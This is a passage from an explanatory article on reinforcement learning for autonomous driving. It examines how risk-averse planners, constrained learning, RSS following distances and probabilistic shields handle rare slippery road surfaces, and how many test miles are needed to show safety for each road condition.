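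A sudden change of surface is harder still. A car that reaches an icy bridge after 10 km of dry asphalt has plenty of evidence of good grip, but none of it applies to the ice. Training can include such changes. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained on both asphalt and ice consistently handled abrupt changes in friction better than policies trained on asphalt alone. But two of the policies trained on both succeeded in only 39% and 19.5% of turns on ice. SceneFactory cannot test sudden changes of surface because friction is uniform within each of its worlds.

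Even perfect inference would come too late for some changes. To slow from 25 metres per second to 9, a car needs about 35 metres if it brakes hard on dry asphalt and about 280 metres if it starts braking on the ice, so the policy needs information about the ice before the car reaches it.

### Planning from a preview of the road

Mazouchi, Nageshrao and Modares (2021), in *A Risk-Averse Preview-based Q-Learning Algorithm*, developed a planner for motorways that uses sensor information about the road ahead. Q-learning is a value-based method, like the one that trained Hoel's truck, and Q is the estimated value of an action in a given state. The planner works as follows:

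1. It divides the road ahead into a grid. In the motorway test the grid has 11 by 39 cells, each 2 metres wide and 3.5 metres long. The car crosses one cell in about 0.2 seconds, so the grid covers the next eight seconds.
2. It predicts where other vehicles will be and labels the cells. A cell is "unsafe" if it leads to a crash, "high-risk" if an emergency manoeuvre may well fail to prevent one, and "low-risk" if the car could escape by braking hard or swerving.
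3. It gives each cell a random cost, with a higher average for more dangerous cells and a negative cost for the goal.
4. It calculates Q from imagined moves across the grid, so the car does not have to try dangerous moves to learn about them.

The calculation uses the entropic risk measure. With costs instead of returns, the rule is

$$Q(s,a) = g(s,a) + \frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\kappa\gamma\min_{a'}Q(s',a')}\Big], \qquad \kappa > 0$$

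where g is the risk-adjusted cost of the next move and κ sets the degree of caution. Suppose one path costs 10 for certain, while another costs nothing nine times in ten and 90 once in ten. The second has the lower average, 9, so a risk-neutral planner takes it. With κ at 0.02 and no discounting, its risk-adjusted cost is about 20, and the cautious planner takes the first.

A separate program keeps checking whether the planned path still avoids the high-risk and unsafe cells. If the path has become too dangerous, a safety controller takes over briefly and the planner replans with the latest information. In the motorway simulation, this happened after four seconds.

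This design can respond to a sudden change if the sensors detect it in time, but it offers little protection against a wrong preview. Mazouchi and colleagues assume that the car's perception does not deteriorate. If the sensors misclassify an icy cell as safe, the planner assigns it a cost of about zero with almost no spread, and raising κ makes no difference. Maps of measured friction, such as Ojala's, could supply what a camera misses, but they can miss ice that forms after the last car has passed.

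The motorway test also uses only part of what a preview offers. The car moves at a constant speed and can only go straight, left or right, so it could steer round an icy patch in one lane but could not slow down for ice across the whole road. The friction coefficient stays at 0.8, so the test includes no ice. The discount factor is 0.3 per move, so a penalty one second ahead counts for about 0.2% of its value, and a penalty two seconds ahead for less than 0.001%. A distant hazard can still affect the choice between two paths that are equally good nearby, but almost any nearby penalty outweighs it.

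Over ten simulated runs, the car's position varied much less with the cautious planner than with the risk-neutral one. In a second simulation, the car overtakes a bicycle before a junction where another car is approaching. The simulations show that the cautious planner works, but they don't measure how often the car would crash.

### Snow and fog in simulation

Researchers also use similar surface names for very different levels of friction. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) trains policies to keep to a lane when snow hides the markings, and sets μ to 0.5 to represent ice or packed snow. *VLM-CASE* gives snow less than half that value. At 25 metres per second, a car stops in 64 metres at μ = 0.5, a fifth of the distance it needs at μ = 0.1. The lane-keeping paper concludes that its policies are ready for real hardware because their steering and throttle commands are smooth, but smooth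 commands in a simulator are weak evidence about a real car on snow.

Other tests change only what the car can see. In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the CARLA simulator in heavy rain at night and in dense fog, then moved it to other simulated towns. It succeeded on every route in one town without further training, and on 85% of routes in another with their full transfer method. According to Zhu and colleagues' comparison of simulators, CARLA's weather does not affect tyre friction, so the rain in these tests would make the road harder to see but not slippery.

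Uddin and colleagues use disagreement among several critics to limit random exploration during training. After training, the car runs only the policy, so unlike Hoel's truck, it has no separate check that makes it stop in unfamiliar situations.

The physical tests used small cars. The racing car drove on a slippery indoor track, where it averaged 5.77 seconds a lap against 5.94 for an expert human driver. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, trained a policy in a simulator with randomised tyre properties, then ran it on a one-tenth-scale car. Both cars relied on motion-capture cameras to track their position. These results show that policies trained in simulation can control a real car at the limit of its grip. None of these experiments tested a full-size car on a real wet, snowy or icy road.

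### Conditions missing from training

All three ways of adapting assume that training included something like the current road. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, ask how a program could become careful in a situation it has never encountered. Their opening example is a self-driving car's first snowfall, which makes the road more slippery and changes how it looks.

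Their method trains 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same familiar experience. As with Hoel's ten networks, disagreement among them indicates an unfamiliar situation. The program repeatedly draws N networks at random, finds the k that give its current policy the lowest scores, and adjusts the policy to score better on those. With k = 1 and N = 20, this is close to maximising CVaR at α = 5%. The uncertainty here comes from ignorance instead of chance.

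The first test used pictures. The program earns 1 point for naming a handwritten digit correctly, 0 for a wrong answer, and 0.25 for asking for help. After training on digits, it received pictures of clothing. A program that relied on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. The cautious version asked 89% of the time when it worked out its policy for each picture separately, but only 29% when it worked out one for all the pictures at once. In the second case, the program uses the network that predicts the lowest average score over all the pictures, and that network may still predict a high score on any one of them. Averaging over unfamiliar situations therefore weakens caution, much as averaging over roads does.

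The program also needed enough ordinary experience to learn caution. When the networks trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, stronger risk aversion no longer made the program ask for help, because it had not yet learned that help was reliable. Likewise, a car can fall back on driving slowly only if it has learned in training that driving slowly works.

The driving task uses a small grid with a two-lane road between ditches. The car can see two squares ahead but can travel three squares per step, so it can enter a square it hasn't seen. It gains a point for each square it advances and loses points for entering a ditch or hitting an obstacle, with a larger loss at higher speed. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but they also appeared on the road during testing. The ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious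 ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the method gave weight to their pessimistic predictions.

This is useful evidence that a program can learn caution without a list of dangers, but it covers only half of the snow example. Mohammedalamen and colleagues treat the reward as uncertain but assume that the program has an exact model of how its actions affect the car. In their grid, the penalty for hitting an obstacle is uncertain, but the brakes always work as expected. On snow, a program may correctly rate leaving the road as bad and still wrongly predict that the car will stop in 40 metres. They acknowledge that, in most practical uses, their method would have to allow for uncertainty about the effects of actions. That appears to require policies that depend on the entire history of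 a drive, which quickly become too complex to compute.

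## Safety limits outside the learned objective

The methods described so far train the policy to maximise one score, and safety is only part of what determines that score. Designers can also set a safety limit that the policy must meet whatever its score. Some apply the limit during training, and others put it in a separate program that checks the car's plans on the road. With either approach, the car can meet the limit across all drives combined and still violate it on icy roads.

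### A limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning separates two totals. The return R adds up rewards for progress and comfort, as before, while a cost C adds up penalties for events such as collisions. The aim is then

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

If a collision is assigned a cost of 1 and ends the drive, the expected cost without discounting is the share of drives that end in a collision. A limit d of 0.5% allows a collision in one of every 200 drives.

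Most programs solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on cost. The program trains the policy to maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), and after each round it adjusts the price by a small step η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)\big)$$

Training raises the crash penalty while the policy breaks the safety limit and lowers it once the policy is within the limit, so designers don't have to guess the right penalty.

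The limit still applies to an average. Take two invented policies, with the same mix of roads as before and a limit of 0.5%:

| Road | Share of drives | Crash rate of policy G | Crash rate of policy H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wet | 9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Icy | 1% | 30% | 2% |
| **Average** | | **0.435%** | **0.155%** |

Policy G crashes on almost a third of its icy drives but still stays within the limit. The multiplier falls under either policy, and training will favor G if it has the higher return.

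To protect every road, the constraint has to hold for each condition τ separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid \tau] \le d_\tau \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

This is uniform safety, measured by crash rate. The limits can differ by type of road. If designers allow a crash rate of 0.2% on dry roads, 1% on wet roads and 3% on ice, H passes and G fails. The program now needs one multiplier for each type of road, and only the multiplier for ice increases.

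This calculation counts each road's crash rate in full, however rare the road is, so a simulator can include as many icy drives as the designers like without distorting the constraint. Without extra icy drives, the estimates are poor, because a batch of 10,000 drives has only about 100 on ice, and a policy exactly at the 3% limit could easily crash on none of them or on seven. Designers would have to remove the flooded underpass from the list, because its multiplier would grow without end. They would also have to divide continuous conditions, such as grip, into bands, and a policy could meet the limit for a band as a whole while exceeding it on the most slippery roads in that band.

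### Three manoeuvres at one junction

Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested constrained learning at a simulated crossroads without traffic lights. The program projects the paths of the car and its neighbours a short way ahead, enlarges the cars' outlines by 20% to 50%, and adds a cost wherever two outlines overlap, so the cost starts to accumulate before any crash. A "safe critic" learns to predict the future cost of each action, and the limit on that prediction is 0.05.

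The limit applies to each state, which is stricter than limiting the average cost of a drive. Training penalises only the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds 0.05, so a very safe moment cannot offset a dangerous one. However, the program averages these excesses over all the moments in its memory, so a rare kind of moment has little influence on the result. If the predicted cost of an individual action is too high, a second step adjusts the steering and acceleration up to 50 times, in the direction that lowers the prediction, and stops when the action is within the limit.

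Their full method also has an attention network, which gives more weight to the surrounding cars that matter most for the manoeuvre. They tested each method on 500 drives per manoeuvre. These are the percentages of drives that ended in a collision or off the road, with the average share that ran out of time:

| Method | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
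| SAC, no constraint | 20.4 | 14.6 | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| SAC with a penalty for closeness | 17.6 | 12.8 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 17.4 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| Safe critics and correction only | 13.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention network only | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Full method | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The ordinary multiplier slightly reduced failures on all three manoeuvres. With it, the car failed about twice as often on left turns as on right turns, a difference that can't be seen in the 12.6% average. Training appears to have mixed all three manoeuvres, so this looks like one policy that fails most often on the hardest one. The limit applied to predicted cost, not collisions, so these results don't prove that the policy met its limit while failing on left turns.

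The attention network alone cut the average failure rate from 15.2% to 4.3%, while the safety components alone cut it to 7.6%. A car that misreads the traffic will probably also misjudge the risk of its actions. The learning algorithm also mattered more than the presence of a constraint. CPO, a different constrained method, failed on 25.9% of drives, far more than SAC without any constraint.

The other cars' speeds and positions varied between drives, but the car's tyres behaved the same way throughout. The study compares manoeuvres but not road surfaces.

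### Predicting the next violation

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) used recorded traffic instead of a designed junction. They took 5,000 training and 1,000 test scenarios each from Waymo's dataset and from the Boston scenarios in nuPlan, a planning benchmark. A simulator replayed the scenarios with other vehicles that reacted to the car. A collision or a departure from the road had a cost of 2.

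They trained five constrained algorithms, each with and without an extra network that predicts how many steps remain before the next violation. It looks up to 60 steps ahead and gives a probability for each two-step interval. The policy receives these probabilities along with its usual observations, so it can respond to danger before any cost appears. The average costs per scenario were:

| Algorithm | Waymo | Waymo, with predictions | nuPlan | nuPlan, with predictions |
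|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.26 | 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2.49 | 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 2.75 |

The predictions lowered the cost in seven of the ten comparisons and more than doubled it in two. Only P3O had both a lower cost and a higher success rate on both datasets. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report many of the differences as statistically significant, but their tests compare results scenario by scenario. These tests provide good evidence that the trained policies differ, but weaker evidence of what retraining would produce.

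PPO-Lagrangian's cost on the Waymo scenarios averaged 2.03, with a standard deviation of 8.03. Because costs cannot be negative, a spread that wide suggests that a small number of scenarios account for much of the total. A policy can meet a limit on average cost despite having a few such scenarios. The study does not break its results down by weather or surface, so readers cannot tell whether the high-cost scenarios share a road condition.

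A policy can also become less safe when the mix of roads changes. OnCRPO had an average cost of 7.61 on the Waymo scenarios when trained on nuPlan, compared with 2.61 when trained on Waymo. TRPO-PID had a cost of 9.70 on nuPlan when trained on Waymo, compared with 2.49 when trained on nuPlan. Some policies transferred well. CPO with predictions had a lower cost on nuPlan after training on Waymo (0.86) than after training on nuPlan (1.33), perhaps because the Waymo scenarios are more varied and have more traffic.

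In the closest thing to a weather test, Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors (Gaussian noise) to the car's simulated lidar (laser range) readings, citing rain and fog as reasons. At low levels of noise, CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10, but it stayed below 3 with the predictions. However, Gaussian noise does not reproduce the systematic way real fog hides distant objects, and the test left the car's grip unchanged.

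### Putting the risk in the reward

A simpler option is to replace the constraint with a risk penalty in the reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) points out that with many common rewards, a car stuck behind an obstacle can earn more by hitting it than by waiting, because lost progress adds up while the collision penalty applies only once. The paper's reward doesn't penalise running out of time, and it includes a risk term that grows as the car gets too close to other vehicles or obstacles.

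They trained a car with and without this term in the CARLA simulator, then tested it at three junctions it had not seen:

| Traffic density | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with it | Left the road without it | Left the road with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 75% | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by 16 to 24 percentage points, but the car left the road much more often, so the total for both kinds of failure fell by only 9 to 15 points. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the extra departures in dense traffic as a necessary trade-off. The terminal penalties don't explain the change, because the penalty for leaving the road is at least as large as the penalty for a collision. The risk term may be pushing the car sideways, away from traffic and off the road.

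A fixed weight also fixes how much progress can offset a given risk. With the published weights, one step at the greatest possible risk loses about 1 point, and one step at top speed earns 1. Unlike a fixed weight, a multiplier would have kept increasing the penalty for risk while the car was colliding in 38.8% of drives. Both methods combine all the drives into one total, so a rare road has little effect.

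### Learned desires and a fixed planner

The 2016 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that rare accidents make the return too noisy to learn from. As a solution, it proposed dividing the driving policy into two parts and applying reinforcement learning to only one of them.

The learned part outputs "desires", which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for every other vehicle (give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep a distance from it). A non-learned planner uses the desires to assign a penalty to each possible path. If the label is "give way", for example, a path gets a higher penalty unless the car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle. Hard constraints rule out any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle should be at about the same time. The planner selects the path with the lowest penalty from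 those that remain. If training goes badly, the desires may be strange, but the car still follows a path that meets the constraints.

Setting safety limits outside the learned objective removes the trade-off between safety and reward on both dry and icy roads. But a constraint on planned positions protects the car only if it can follow the plan. A planner that assumes dry asphalt may choose a path that requires braking at 6 metres per second squared, when tyres on ice can provide only about 1.

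A planned path can also be free of collisions when a crash is already unavoidable, because the path is so short. In the published version, it has ten points 0.1 seconds apart, so it covers one second. At 16 metres per second, the speed the paper assumes for its merging example, a car on ice slows by only 1 metre per second in that time and needs about 130 metres to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied the design to a difficult merge, where vehicles arrive from both sides and some must cross over. They used their company's software and data, and they call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. They report no collision rates to compare with those of other methods.

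### A following distance for each surface

A year later, the same researchers replaced predicted positions with worst-case assumptions in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can stop others from swerving into it, so they aim for a car that never causes an accident, provided that other drivers behave within reasonable limits.

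They build the model from five common-sense rules, covering following distance, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and the duty to avoid an accident if possible. The first is not to hit the car in front. It leads to a minimum gap:

$$d_{\min} = \max\!\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The front car brakes suddenly, at no more than b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

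If the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds before it must brake at b_min or harder, and it keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. When several cars are nearby, the program computes the highest acceleration allowed for each one and uses the lowest. The rule applies to both learned and hand-written policies.

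Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the response takes 0.5 seconds, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time:

| | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest braking by the rear car, b_min (m/s²) | 4 | 1.5 |
| Hardest braking by the front car, b_max (m/s²) | 8 | 3 |
| Distance covered while responding | 13 m | 13 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 85 m | 225 m |
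| Front car's braking distance | 39 m | 104 m |
| **Minimum gap** | **58 m** | **134 m** |

A rule with dry-road values fails on the slippery road. If the rear car keeps a gap of 58 metres and the front car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the two collide about 7.8 seconds later. By then the front car has nearly stopped, but the rear car is still travelling at 15 metres per second. The proof remains correct, but it assumes that the rear car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, which is impossible on this surface.

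The values for slippery roads are also unsuitable for ice, where no car can brake at 1.5 m/s². With b_min at 0.5 m/s², b_max at 1 m/s² and an acceleration of 1 m/s², the minimum gap is about 350 metres. A patch of ice can also require a larger gap than a uniformly slippery road. If the front car has reached dry asphalt and can brake at 8 m/s², while the rear car is still on the slippery part and can brake at only 1.5 m/s², the gap has to be about 199 metres.

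Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the parameters of their safe-distance rule can take different values on wet, icy and snowy roads, and they want regulators to help decide them. With the right values for each surface, the rule gives every road its own minimum safe distance, however rare that road is, but the car has to know which surface it is on.

Other systems use the formula with a single set of values. Abouelazm and colleagues, for example, always use braking rates of 4 and 8 metres per second squared in the risk term of their reward. For two of their cars, both moving at 4 metres per second, this gives a desired gap of 4.7 metres. With rates of 1.5 and 3, as on a slippery road, the gap would be 10 metres, so the penalty would fade when the car had less than half the distance it needed.

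Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use a similar safe distance, but to help choose which of up to 11 small networks control the car. The networks are for tasks such as keeping or changing lane. They want to avoid the jolt that can occur when a learned policy abruptly hands over to a separate safety controller. They report better safety and efficiency than earlier methods in simulated two-lane traffic. However, the simulator gives the car the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and a safe distance is less reliable when a car has to measure these itself.

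### Shields with a budget for failure

A shield can enforce a fixed rule such as RSS by replacing any action that breaks it. But a shield that blocked every action with any chance of a crash would never let the car move, so probabilistic shields allow some risk. The designers choose the largest acceptable probability p of breaking a safety rule during the drive, and the shield tracks how much of that allowance remains.

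Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to cases where nobody knows the exact probabilities. Their shield first calculates, for each state s, an upper bound β(s) on the probability of a violation if the car acts as safely as it can. In a state where the rule is already broken, β is 1. Elsewhere it satisfies

$$\beta(s) \;\ge\; \min_a \max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mu}\big[\beta(s')\big]$$

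μ ranges over all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The calculation assumes that the car takes the safest action and that the transition probabilities are the worst plausible ones for that action. During the drive, the shield allows only choices whose worst-case expected use of the budget is no more than what remains.

Suppose a car at a junction has a remaining risk budget of 1%, meaning that its chance of a crash from here on may be at most 1%. Pulling out now has a 2% chance of causing a crash, and waiting is safe. The shield allows a policy that pulls out half the time, because its overall chance of a crash is 1%. That policy uses up the whole budget, even on the drives where the car happens to wait. Only a policy that is certain to wait keeps the full 1% for later.

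The allowance for uncertain odds matters most when crashes are rare. If a manoeuvre has gone well 1,000 times out of 1,000, a shield that relies on the observed frequency puts its risk at zero, but at 95% confidence the true risk could be as high as 0.3%. With a risk budget of 0.1%, a robust shield would block the manoeuvre until the data included about 3,000 attempts without a crash. It therefore starts out strict and loosens as evidence accumulates. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, robust shields kept agents safe when the odds were unknown, and the agents' returns improved with more data. Shields that relied on observed frequencies sometimes failed.

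They also prove that the shield allows every policy that is safe in the model and no others. Allowing every safe policy helps performance, but it can leave rare roads unprotected. Suppose the model covers a mix of roads, 1% of them icy, and the budget allows the safety rule to be broken on 1% of drives. A policy that crashes on every icy drive and never crashes elsewhere stays within that budget, so the shield has to allow it. As with the limit on average cost, the whole budget can be used up on one kind of road. Designers can prevent this by giving each road condition its own budget when the drive begins.

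The data also have to match the road conditions the car will face. If the records combine dry and icy drives without labeling them, the estimated chance of stopping in time is an average of the two. The confidence level accounts for random sampling error, but not for surfaces missing from the data.

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a much looser check. Its system learns a model of how surrounding vehicles will react, uses it to predict the risk of each action, and trains the policy with a multiplier on that risk. When the predicted risk is too high during a test drive, the system adds random noise to the action. This may steer the car away from a bad action, but nothing ensures that the new action is safer.

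They compared their method with SAC plus an ordinary multiplier, among others, in simulated city traffic:

| Route | Collisions, SAC with a multiplier | Collisions, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn at one junction | 1–5% | 2% |
| Straight across one junction | 1–2% | 0–1% |
| Two junctions with traffic lights | 18–23% | 5–9% |
| Long mixed route | 18% | 6% |

The ranges cover lighter and heavier traffic. The table shows that a method can look safe at a single junction and do badly on a longer drive. It does not show one policy concentrating its failures on particular routes, because Hu and colleagues seem to have trained a separate policy for each route.

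### Whether such limits make cars too timid

In a separate test on the route with two sets of traffic lights, Hu and colleagues included a simple hand-written rule that adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. In heavy traffic, the car using this rule collided in 3% of runs, compared with 21% for SAC with a multiplier. But it scored lower on a measure that combines success with speed, so it must have driven more slowly. Critics of fixed rules argue that this is typical, and that a car with too many rules will hold up traffic or fail to merge.

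RSS can have this effect if its parameters are too pessimistic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if b_max were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. On the dry road in the example, the minimum gap would rise from 58 to 97 metres. They also reject the idea that a careful car must never affect anyone else's driving, because such a car could change lanes only when the gap was big enough that no one else had to adjust.

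The evidence from learned constraints is mixed. In the junction study by Leng and colleagues, adding the safety components to the attention network reduced failures on left turns from 4.8% to 2.8%, but increased the share of drives that ran out of time from zero to 1.4%. Most people would probably accept that trade-off. The full method averaged 8.4 metres per second, compared with 9.4 for SAC without a constraint. The target speed in the reward was 9, so part of the difference is less speeding.

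Keswani and Bhattacharyya found a clearer case of excessive caution. Adding predictions to CPO lowered its cost on the Waymo scenarios by about a quarter, but its success rate fell from 88% to 82%. Adding them to PPO-Lagrangian lowered the cost and raised the success rate from 81% to 90%. A safety layer therefore doesn't always slow a car down, and its effect depends on the policy it is added to. Kamran and colleagues' results also support this, since their quantile network took only about half as long to cross as an ordinary network with the same shield.

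The objection is strongest when one set of limits has to cover every surface. A car with fixed values would have to keep 134 metres from the vehicle ahead even on dry roads to be safe on the example's slippery road. If every car did this at 25 metres per second, a lane could carry about 650 cars an hour, compared with about 1,400 at a gap of 58 metres. A car with information about the surface can keep the shorter gap on dry asphalt. On the slippery road it can slow to 15 metres per second, where the minimum gap is about 56 metres.

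## Checking safety separately for each road condition

A designer who sets a separate limit for each road surface also has to show that the car meets each limit. This takes far more driving than showing that the average is acceptable, because each surface needs its own evidence, and evidence for rare surfaces accumulates slowly.

### How many miles a claim takes

Suppose a car drives n miles without a fatal crash. Its true rate of fatal crashes, λ, is probably low, but it need not be zero. If crashes are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

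$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a car drives n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate is about 3/n per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, the car has to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

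If the car has driven 300 million miles without a fatal crash and 1% of them were icy, it has driven only 3 million miles on ice. The upper bound on its fatal crash rate on ice is then one per million miles, 100 times higher than the bound for all roads combined. Reaching the same bound for ice would take 300 million icy miles without a fatal crash, or 30 billion miles in total if 1% are icy.

The requirement of 300 million miles for the average assumes no fatal crashes. A single one raises it to about 474 million. If a car's true fatal crash rate is 20% below that of human drivers, it typically takes about 5 billion miles to show that the car is safer, because only then does the upper bound fall below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds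 of billions, which existing test fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive. They concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

The limit for ice can differ from the limit for dry roads. If people accept ten times the risk on ice, 30 million icy miles are enough, or 3 billion miles in total. But basing that limit on how well people drive on ice requires knowing how often they crash on ice and how many miles they drive on it.

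Testing more conditions also makes a safe car more likely to fail. Suppose a regulator lists 20 conditions and passes a car only if it completes the required miles in each one without an event. A car whose event rate is over the limit in any condition has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. But a car whose true rate is a tenth of the limit everywhere has a 74% chance of passing each condition and only about one chance in 400 of passing all 20. Allowing up to three events per condition, while requiring about 2.6 times the miles, raises that car's chance of passing all 20 to roughly 85%.

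### Ways to need fewer miles

The cheapest saving is to count events that happen more often than deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* lists the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used. The rule of three turns them into the following distances, assuming the same limit on ice as elsewhere:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no event | Total miles needed if ice is 1% |
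|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 27.5 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 390 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 160 million |
| Any crash (estimated) | 382 | 0.8 million | 80 million |

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued for counting crashes, because seat belts and air bags, which a driverless car still has, stop many crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of the RAND graph, about a million miles would show that the car crashes no more often than people do, and 100 cars could drive that in a year. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the car drives "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. A million miles with the usual mix of road conditions includes 10,000 on ice, where a car could crash 100 times as often as the average human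 driver and still have a 2% chance of finishing without a crash.

Bishop's argument also assumes a fixed ratio between crashes and deaths. That ratio may vary with road conditions, since a slow slide into a kerb on ice counts as one crash, and so does hitting a stationary lorry at full speed in fog. It may also differ between automated and human-driven cars.

Targeted driving means sending the cars to icy roads. This cuts the required distance from 30 billion miles to 300 million, but a fleet that covers a million miles a year would still need 300 years. If the event counted were a reported crash, the same fleet would need less than two years. Targeted driving assumes that the chosen roads resemble the icy roads passengers will use. A frozen test track has the right grip but lacks commuter traffic, and a crew that tests only on quiet icy mornings won't collect data on evening rush-hour traffic.

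Simulation can supply any number of icy miles. A billion of them would give a very precise estimate of the crash rate in the simulator, but the margin of error would not include the difference between simulated ice and real ice. In SceneFactory, a policy that always reached its goal with simplified vehicle physics did so less than half the time with fuller physics, which shows how much such a difference can matter. Designers therefore need to check the simulator against some real driving in each condition.

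Statistical pooling uses results from other conditions to improve the estimate for a rare one. Suppose a car has averaged 2 crashes per million miles elsewhere, and an analyst gives that figure the weight of a million miles. The car then has one crash in 100,000 miles on ice. The raw rate is 10 per million miles, but one crash is thin evidence. The pooled estimate is

$$\frac{2 + 1}{1{,}000{,}000 + 100{,}000} \approx 2.7 \text{ per million miles}$$

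Pooling is sensible if icy roads are much like the others. But if the true rate on ice is 10 crashes per million miles, pooling hides the problem the analyst was looking for. Even after a million icy miles and ten crashes, the pooled estimate would be only 6. Pooling wet roads with slightly wetter ones is easier to defend than pooling ice with everything else. A report should always print the raw counts alongside the pooled estimates.

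### Rare-event testing

Simulated miles are also mostly uneventful, and a tester can skip many of them by making dangerous events more common and correcting for it afterwards. With N simulated encounters x, drawn with probability q(x) instead of their natural probability p(x), the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

These are the same weights that CeSoR uses in training. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in a million encounters, and the car crashes in one of every 20 such cut-ins. It then crashes once in 20 million encounters, so a tester who simulated cut-ins at their real frequency would need a billion encounters to see about 50 crashes. If the tester makes one encounter in ten a dangerous cut-in, 10,000 encounters produce about 50 crashes. Cut-ins are then 100,000 times as common as in real traffic,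 so each crash counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. The total is 0.0005 crashes in 10,000 encounters, which is again one in 20 million.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) tested complete driving systems by making rare events more common in simulation. The hard part is choosing what to make more common. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) treated this choice as a sequence of decisions, which led to algorithms that resemble policy-gradient and value-based learning.

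The best-known version comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). Their learning program controls the surrounding traffic rather than the car under test, and it learns when another driver should do something dangerous. Ordinary training struggles with this, much as it does with rare accidents, because almost every moment of a drive is harmless and adds only noise. Feng and colleagues made the training data "dense" by deleting those moments and joining the critical ones together. They tested a real automated car on a track, surrounded by simulated vehicles, and reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

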